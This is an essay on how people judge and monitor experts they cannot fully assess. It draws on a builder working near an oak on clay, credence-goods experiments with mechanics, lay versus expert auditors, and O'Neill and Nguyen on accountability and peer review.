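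A refusal may be the most useful signal. If the builder says that she has never worked on clay this close to a large tree and that her client should ask an engineer, she loses part of the job. Her client learns something about her honesty, and a little about her competence, because she recognised a problem that a worse builder would have missed. Jones doesn't think her lack of skill with clay is a moral failing. Nobody is competent at everything, and she has done right by her client if she makes clear what he can't count on her for.

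### The truster's own competence

Some people are better than others at deciding whom to trust, and Carter treats this as a skill. Someone has it if, in normal conditions, their trust turns out well often enough. How often is enough depends on the activity. A good baseball batter may hit safely only three times in ten, but someone who stays on a bicycle only three times in ten can't ride one.

Carter also judges a truster's skill only under normal conditions. A driver who crashes after someone has swapped the speed limit signs hasn't shown that she is a bad driver. Similarly, Carter wouldn't fault a truster for believing a fake doctor whom even the most careful person couldn't have detected. Nor would he test a truster's skill in cases where betrayal would be extraordinarily profitable or the task extraordinarily hard.

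Someone skilled at trusting can still trust too much. Carter imagines a Mr X who has read several self-help books and now overestimates his charm. Mr X tells a secret to a Mrs Y, who keeps it. Trusting her is reasonable because she has little to gain by telling. But he would have told her a far more valuable secret just as readily. He doesn't know the limits of his skill at trusting, like a basketball player who scores from within his range without knowing where it ends.

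Carter thinks the best kind of trust also involves knowing the limits of your own judgement and letting that knowledge guide you. He describes a Sherlock who correctly sees that he can safely trust Mrs Hudson with a task, but who is bored, so he ignores what he knows and decides by flipping a coin.

This is good advice for the householder. He may have hired dozens of people at his office and become a fine judge of who is lazy or dishonest. He can use that skill on builders, because laziness and dishonesty look much the same in any trade. But he has had no practice at judging who understands clay, and he may not notice that he is relying on confidence he earned at the office. If he knows the limits of his judgement, he will find an engineer.

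### The mechanic's three ways to cheat

Goldman's example of the car that starts again is incomplete, because the owner can see that the repair worked but not whether a cheaper one would have worked too. Economists call such a repair a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. People who buy a credence good may never learn whether they bought what they needed. By contrast, they know what they are getting when they buy petrol, and they can judge clothes by looking at them and wine by drinking it.

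Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe three ways in which a mechanic can exploit this:

- Overtreatment: he replaces the whole gearbox when a new seal would have done.
- Undertreatment: he fits the seal when the car needs a gearbox, so the customer pays and the car still doesn't work.
- Overcharging: he fits the seal, which is all the car needs, and bills for a gearbox.

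The rival builder's piles could be overtreatment. If the householder buys them and the walls never crack, he will probably recommend the rival to his friends, even though a trench foundation might have worked just as well.

Some evidence suggests that experts do take advantage. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. Doctors may be healthier than their patients, but they are also harder to talk into an operation. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, Toshiaki Iizuka found that the profit on each drug influenced their prescriptions even after allowing for the patients' health. This finding supports consulting an engineer who doesn't sell piles.

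### What protected customers in the laboratory

To find out what protects customers, Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment with 936 students. In each of 16 rounds, a customer had a problem that was equally likely to need a small repair or a big one, and only the seller knew which. The small repair cost the seller 2 points and the big one 6. A repair was worth 10 points to the customer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. The seller named a price for each repair, and the customer decided whether to deal with her. If he refused, each got 1.6 points.

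Without protection, there should be no trade between selfish people. The seller will always do the small repair and bill for the big one. Since the small repair solves the problem only half the time, it is worth 5 points on average, and the customer won't pay more than 3. At that price the seller makes 1 point, so she would rather not trade.

The researchers varied four things:

- Liability: the seller had to solve the problem.
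- Verifiability: the seller had to bill for the repair she had actually done.
- Reputation: customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition: customers could choose among four sellers after seeing their prices.

They tested all 16 combinations. The table shows seven of them, with the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved:

| Protection | Customers who traded | Gains achieved | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
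|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 14% | 64% | 62% |

Liability clearly did the most good. Most sellers still overcharged, but this cost customers little because the two prices were usually close together. Customers paid more on average, about 7.8 points instead of 7.1, but were still much better off.

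In theory, verifiability should have worked just as well. A seller could charge 6 for the small repair and 10 for the big one, make 4 points on either, and have no reason to do the wrong one. But sellers set prices with equal profits only about 4 per cent of the time. They most often charged 6 and 8, which made the small repair twice as profitable. Even at prices of 4 and 8, where the seller makes 2 points on either repair, some sellers did the big one for customers who needed the small one. Such a customer gets 6 points from the small repair and only 2 from the big one, and Dulleck and colleagues attribute the sellers' choice to a dislike of ending up with less than the customer. An earlier theoretical paper by two of them had recommended asking mechanics to put the old parts in the boot. They now concede that this is practically no help, much as Shapiro said of the driver who gets her old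 parts back.

Reputation brought in more customers and reduced overcharging, but sellers undertreated about as often as before. Customers who needed only the small repair got a working car even from a seller who undertreated others, and may have gone back to that seller. In related experiments where buyers could always detect cheating, reputation helped much more. Customers in this experiment also knew only their own experience, so reviews from hundreds of strangers might work better.

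Competition cut prices by about 2 points and increased trade, but it did not make sellers more honest. When sellers were not liable, customers earned less on average than they would have by refusing to trade, unless they had both verifiable bills and a choice of sellers. With no protection at all, customers earned about 1 point, compared with 1.6 for refusing to trade.

Even without any of these protections, more than a quarter of sellers did the right repair in every round, while a similar share always did the small repair and billed for the big one. Customers had no good way to tell the two groups apart.

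Liability is harder to arrange outside a laboratory. The experiment's rules prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, but a householder has to sue. A court can't easily measure pain, and it may not be able to tell whether a wall cracked because of the builder or because the owner planted a willow beside it. Dulleck and colleagues add that real experts can misdiagnose a problem. The risk of being sued for doing too little also gives doctors a reason to provide unnecessary treatment.

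The experiment also did not directly test incompetence, because every seller knew what the customer needed and could supply it. Liability forced dishonest sellers to meet that need, but no rule can make an ignorant builder understand clay. Liability may still help the householder choose a builder. As with the builders' association's guarantee, a low price for a builder's own guarantee suggests that her work is usually good. But she has to know how often her work fails, and she has to still be in business when the wall cracks. An overconfident builder will also offer a cheap guarantee, and may go bankrupt honouring it.

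### Honest enough, but for which job?

These grounds don't all support the same conclusion about the builder:

| What the householder learns | Evidence that she can do the work | Evidence that she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Her foundations on clay have stood for fifteen years | Strong | Some |
| Engineers who checked for themselves agree with her plan | Good for the plan, less for her building | Little |
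| She has a certificate | Depends on who examined her | Little |
| She had an answer to every objection | Weak | Little |
| She gains nothing from her advice | None | Good |
| She admits what she can't do | Some, if she knows her limits | Good |
| She offers a cheap guarantee | Some, if she knows her failure rate | Some |

Honesty is often easier to investigate than competence, so a careful householder can end up with excellent evidence that his builder means well and very little that she can do the job. Evidence of her honesty can't make up for doubt about her competence. If he is certain that she is honest but puts the chance that she can build on clay at 70 per cent, then the chance of good work is at most 70 per cent, however much more he learns about her character. With £10,000 to gain and £40,000 to lose, he needs the chance of good work to be above 80 per cent to hire her without a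 surveyor.

Her honesty is still useful because he can believe what she tells him about her past work. If she has built thirty roofs but never dug a trench in clay, he has good reason to give her the roof. He would do better with the rival for the foundations, provided the rival's old extensions are still standing and an independent engineer agrees about the oak.

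## Whether a monitor can know less than the agent

An engineer who can tell whether the oak will crack the walls must know more about clay than the builder does. But the householder can't judge the engineer's skill any better than the builder's, and the engineer may have trained with the builder or hope to work with her again. The householder could ask his brother to watch the builder instead. His brother is certainly on his side but knows no more about foundations than the householder does.

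The brother may not notice that a neatly dug trench is half a metre too shallow. He may also object to good work. Stiff concrete looks wrong to someone who has never poured any, and if he makes the builder add water until it flows easily, the concrete will be weaker.

Scientists have faced the second problem. Moore (2018) discusses the philosopher Stephen John's argument that many people judge research by a "folk philosophy of science" that bears little resemblance to how scientists work. In 2009, hackers published emails between climate scientists. John suggests that this openness made some readers' beliefs less accurate, because they wrongly thought the scientists had broken the standards of their own field and so rejected sound findings.

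In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, Holst and Molander think the usual objections to giving experts a political role are flawed or ill-conceived. They see the real problem as designing institutions that ensure experts are experts and use their competence properly. Some of that work needs other experts, but non-experts can do a surprising amount of it.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

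Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051. Checking that 83 × 97 is right takes a minute and needs only school arithmetic. So a monitor who could never have found the answer can still catch a wrong one. But to check by hand the true claim that no such pair exists for 8,053, you would have to try dividing it by all 24 prime numbers from 2 to 89.

Building work is similar. If a rival says the trench is only 60 centimetres deep at the far end, the brother can measure it. But no single measurement would let him confirm the builder's claim that nothing is wrong with the foundations. He is therefore better at following up a specific complaint than at judging whether the work is sound.

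Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, calls a result a litmus test if it reliably picks out real experts and non-experts can see that it does. Bridge-builders have one, because anybody can see whether a bridge has fallen down. Non-experts often choose a bad test, though. Some readers concluded that wine expertise didn't exist after newspapers reported that wine experts couldn't tell red wine from white. That was a poor test, because some white wines are rich and heavy and some reds are delicate. The tasters were also students rather than experienced professionals.

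A lay monitor can also check whether someone has followed a procedure. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes how intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short list of precautions for putting a catheter, or tube, into a large vein, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin. Staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 about a year and a half later. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the fall.

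A nurse can enforce such a list without knowing how to insert the tube. But experts had to work out which steps mattered, so she is applying their knowledge as well as her own. The list also doesn't help with problems the experts didn't foresee, like soft ground in a trench where the drawings show firm clay.

Checking for conflicts of interest and checking records take even less technical skill. The brother can ask whether the surveyor has ever worked for the builder, and compare the delivery notes with the bags of cement on the site. He may be better at this than another builder, who might think it rude to ask.

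### What a surveyor, an auditor and a second doctor can find

The surveyor probably can't lay bricks as well as the builder, but he has seen more failed walls. Before the concrete is poured, he can measure the trench, inspect the steel and push a rod into any ground that seems soft. A month later, he can only look for cracks and check whether the floor is level. Even if he comes before the pour, he may not know how the clay will behave in a dry summer without sending a sample to a laboratory.

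A financial auditor usually knows less about a business than its managers do, but she can still ask the bank how much money the company has, count some of the stock and compare invoices with deliveries. Because she checks only a sample, she can miss a lot. If one invoice in a hundred is false and she checks 60 at random, she has only about a 45 per cent chance of seeing a false one, and she may not recognise a good forgery.

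She has more trouble with judgements about the future. If a drug company values an unfinished drug at £50 million, the figure depends on whether the drug will work, and the company's own scientists know most about that. She can check their arithmetic and ask why they are more hopeful than last year. She will probably have to hire a scientist to challenge the forecast itself.

When a patient asks for a second opinion, the second doctor is a monitor with much the same training as the first doctor, the agent. The second doctor can reread a scan and notice a shadow that the first one missed. In *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), Monica Van Such and colleagues looked at 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The clinic's final diagnosis matched the original for 12 per cent of them, was more precise for 66 per cent and was distinctly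 different for 21 per cent.

Clinicians tend to refer their hardest cases, so these figures don't mean that a fifth of all diagnoses are wrong. The patients also couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which doctor was right. Agreement can mislead too, but a patient can make it more informative by asking the second doctor to read the scan before hearing the first one's opinion.

### When experts must explain themselves to outsiders

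A monitor's ignorance limits what he can find, but Nguyen thinks it can also make the agent worse at her job. When non-experts oversee experts, they ask for reasons they can follow, but they can't follow many of an expert's real reasons. A statistician can write hers out in full, but only another statistician can assess them. An experienced paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is ill, from its colour, movements and the way it looks at her, without being able to turn this into an argument. So experts come under pressure to find other reasons, and Nguyen argues that this distorts what they say and do.

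He illustrates this with the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds the arts in the United States. Its critics in Congress suspected favouritism, and complained that plays it had supported did badly at the box office. An official who wants to fund a strange but brilliant play could respond in several ways:

- Deception: she funds the play and invents a reason that Congress will like.
- Limitation: she considers only plays that should sell a decent number of tickets, and picks the best of those.
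- Guidance: she starts looking for hits.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill had already warned that openness encourages deception, and Nguyen adds the other two. He thinks these do more damage than deception because they change which plays get funded. They also become more likely as monitoring improves, because inventing a reason no longer works once Congress can look up the ticket sales itself.

A measure guides experts most when they come to care about it for its own sake. American law schools at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other aims, but within a decade most of their administrators seemed to have made the rankings their main goal. Nguyen thinks such scores attract people by replacing hard questions about what is worth doing with a clear answer.

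In another of his cases, the US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its rating could get worse. Similarly, if a householder's brother insists on a trench exactly one metre deep because that is easy to measure, the builder may stop at a metre when she would otherwise have dug deeper.

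These cases are good evidence that crude oversight can distort expert work. They are weaker evidence about how often it does more harm than good, because Nguyen chose them as stark illustrations and doesn't estimate how much favouritism the same oversight prevented. He accepts that leaving experts unobserved gives them room for bias and corruption as well as skill. The paediatrician may judge very well at a glance, but another doctor's intuition may be a prejudice, which he might notice if he had to explain it.

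Nguyen also accepts that experts sometimes lack part of the knowledge their task requires. A surgeon knows what an operation can do, but the patient knows whether he would rather live longer or keep playing the violin. Programmers who build software to predict reoffending have to choose between ideas of fairness, though they aren't experts on fairness. Outsiders have a stronger case for asking questions in such cases, because they may know something that the experts don't.

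How much an outsider can demand also matters. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* (2025) distinguishes disclosing information, making it accessible to the public, and letting the public criticise and impose sanctions, and argues that each can backfire in a different way. A builder loses very little freedom by keeping photographs of every trench, but much more if her client's brother can stop the job whenever a photograph looks odd to him.

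### Audit by numbers

The accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and called this the audit explosion. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors who can't judge the work tend to inspect the organisation's systems for controlling it. A hospital can then do well in an audit by showing that it has a procedure for reviewing mistakes, whether or not its doctors make fewer of them.

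Power thought audits of this kind could fail in two opposite ways. An organisation may keep its paperwork separate from its real work, so that the audit changes nothing, or it may reorganise the work around what auditors can measure. Nguyen describes much the same two failures in individual experts, calling them deception and guidance.

O'Neill made the criticism famous in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) complains that officials choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, although even the people who devise them know they are only substitutes for the real aims. Schools have a reason to use an exam board that sets easier papers, even if its course is worse. Record-keeping also takes time that doctors could spend with patients.

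O'Neill gives a clearer example in a later article, *Civil Service vs. Public Sector?* (2005). The British government judged secondary schools by how many pupils got at least five good passes at age 16. She reports that half of all pupils reached that target, but only a third did so in English, maths and science. Schools had a strong reason to enter pupils for the subjects they were most likely to pass.

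She blames this partly on a confusion between managing people and holding them to account. A manager sets targets and directs ongoing work, while someone who holds an institution to account judges what it has already done. O'Neill thinks the government claimed to be holding schools and hospitals to account while really managing them from a distance. This hurt ministers too, because voters began to blame them for crowded waiting rooms.

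Defenders of the targets replied that professionals were nostalgic for a time when hospitals ran for the convenience of their consultants. O'Neill answers that objecting to a bad method of accountability isn't the same as objecting to accountability. She is right, but an outsider will find it hard to tell the two objections apart, because the teachers who know best why a measure is misleading are often the ones who would have an easier life without it.

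Another of her arguments is weaker. She points out that people reported less trust in public institutions as audits of those institutions increased, and suggests that auditing may be the wrong remedy. But in the same lectures she argues that polls are poor evidence of whom people trust, because people who say they distrust doctors still want operations. She could reply that she is only judging the reformers by their own standard. Even so, trust might have fallen further without the audits, or scandals might have caused both the distrust and the demand for more audits.

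### Intelligent accountability

O'Neill calls her alternative intelligent accountability. Institutions would have some room to govern themselves in ways that suit their work, within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would explain their successes and failures to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, who would then report on it independently. The reports wouldn't all have to follow one format or reduce everything to standard indicators.

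An engineer checking a builder's work would spend an afternoon with her instead of ticking a box marked "one metre". If she had dug deeper near the oak, the engineer would ask why and could recognise a good answer. This addresses much of Nguyen's worry, because the builder could explain her real reasons.

O'Neill also wants people without expertise to be able to use the results. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says that audit has two purposes, giving institutions a reason to behave well and helping the public decide whom to trust. She mentions consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The signature protects the doctor from being sued, but patients might trust him more if he explained the operation simply and honestly. She doesn't think giving professionals the audit and everyone else the publicity would solve this, because the public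 would then have no real evidence.

The engineer can meet both demands by explaining his findings in plain words and answering questions. But the householder still has to trust the engineer, and Nguyen argues that appointing expert regulators only leaves the public to choose between trusting the regulators and demanding transparency from them. If the public makes regulators justify every decision in simple terms, the regulators will come under the same pressure as the experts they regulate. This fits O'Neill's view that there is no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

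The best response may be to divide the job. The engineer judges the trench, and the brother checks the engineer by finding out who chose him, who pays him, whether he visited, and whether he has ever rejected anyone's foundations. The brother can do this without understanding clay. For fields with no litmus test, Nguyen reports the philosopher Philip Kitcher's suggestion that laypeople can trust a chain of experts. They can see that aeroplanes stay in the air, so they have reason to trust the engineers who design them. Those engineers can assess the materials scientists they rely on, who can assess certain physicists, and so on. A layperson can follow this chain a long way, although he can't check most of its links.

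Intelligent accountability takes a lot of expert time. A government with thousands of schools can't easily send experienced teachers to spend a week in each. Nguyen points out that a scientist who becomes a chief executive may know enough to judge her company's research but not have the time. Crude indicators take much less time, and they do less harm if officials use them only to decide which schools to visit first. A school with strange exam results would then get a visitor who could find out why, instead of an automatic penalty.

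### Leaving it to the profession

Another way to get expert monitoring is to let members of a profession watch each other. A 2013 post in The American Interest gives part of the case for this. Employers can't pay doctors or architects by the piece, because nobody can measure the quality of such complex work precisely enough. Instead, employers rely heavily on the standards professionals have absorbed and their pride in their work, so the professionals in effect monitor themselves. The post also argues that agents often know more than the people giving them orders, about both their subject and local conditions.

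People in the same field can assess reasons that outsiders can't. In one of Nguyen's examples, a philosophy department sends its students' essays to philosophers elsewhere, who can tell whether the students have learned to think clearly. This would reassure someone who trusts philosophers in general but worries about that department. A politician who thinks philosophy is worthless wouldn't be reassured and might ask for the graduates' salaries instead.

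Critics object that professions protect their own members. Doctors in one town refer patients to each other, and a surgeon who reports a colleague's mistake knows that she may need his sympathy after a mistake of her own. People are also unlikely to report a colleague for a bad habit that the whole profession shares.

Scientific journals provide the best measurements of how much peers notice. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three research papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training courses made little difference.

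A reviewer who finds 2.6 of nine errors catches about 29 per cent of them. If three reviewers worked independently and every error was equally hard to spot, together they would catch about 64 per cent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because some errors are obvious to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone. A reviewer doesn't need to find every error to reject a bad paper, but a published paper can still contain serious mistakes.

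In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23 per cent of these papers. Since the conference rejects most submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the organisers had run the process again. Many of the rejected papers may have been sound, because the committees also judged importance and had limited places.

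Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested favouritism more directly in *Nobel and novice* (2022). They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known younger researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the younger author's name. The reviewers had the expertise to judge the paper, but the name seems to have influenced many of them.

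A builder's identity can't easily be hidden from her surveyor in the way that journals can hide authors' names from reviewers. A householder can instead choose a surveyor from another town, who is less likely to know the builder's reputation or need her goodwill.

### Matching the monitor to the work

A lay monitor is enough when he has a reliable test or an expert has already told him what to look for. The brother can measure a trench if an engineer has specified the depth, and he can photograph the steel before the concrete covers it. But if the right depth depends on what the builder finds as she digs, someone on the site has to understand clay.

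An expert is most needed when failure will take years to show. With foundations, an expert's judgement before the concrete is poured is worth much more than the brother's observations afterwards. When a bad result appears quickly and costs little to fix, as with a leaking gutter, the householder may not need a monitor at all.

Peers make sense as monitors when outsiders can't assess the work and the profession has a way to keep friends from judging each other. If every qualified surveyor in town depends on the builder for work, a stranger with a tape measure may be more useful than any of them. He will miss more faults, but he has no reason to hide the ones he sees. A surveyor from another town is better still, though he may share the mistakes of the whole trade. To catch those, the householder needs someone from a neighbouring field, such as a soil scientist.

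Finally, a monitor's power should depend on how much harm it could do by being wrong. A nurse who stops a doctor to make him wash his hands delays him by a minute, so she can safely have that power even if she sometimes misremembers the list. Stopping a surgeon halfway through an operation could kill the patient, so that decision should belong to someone who understands the surgery. The brother could likewise have the right to delay the concrete for half an hour while he phones the engineer, but he shouldn't be able to tell the builder how much water to put in it.
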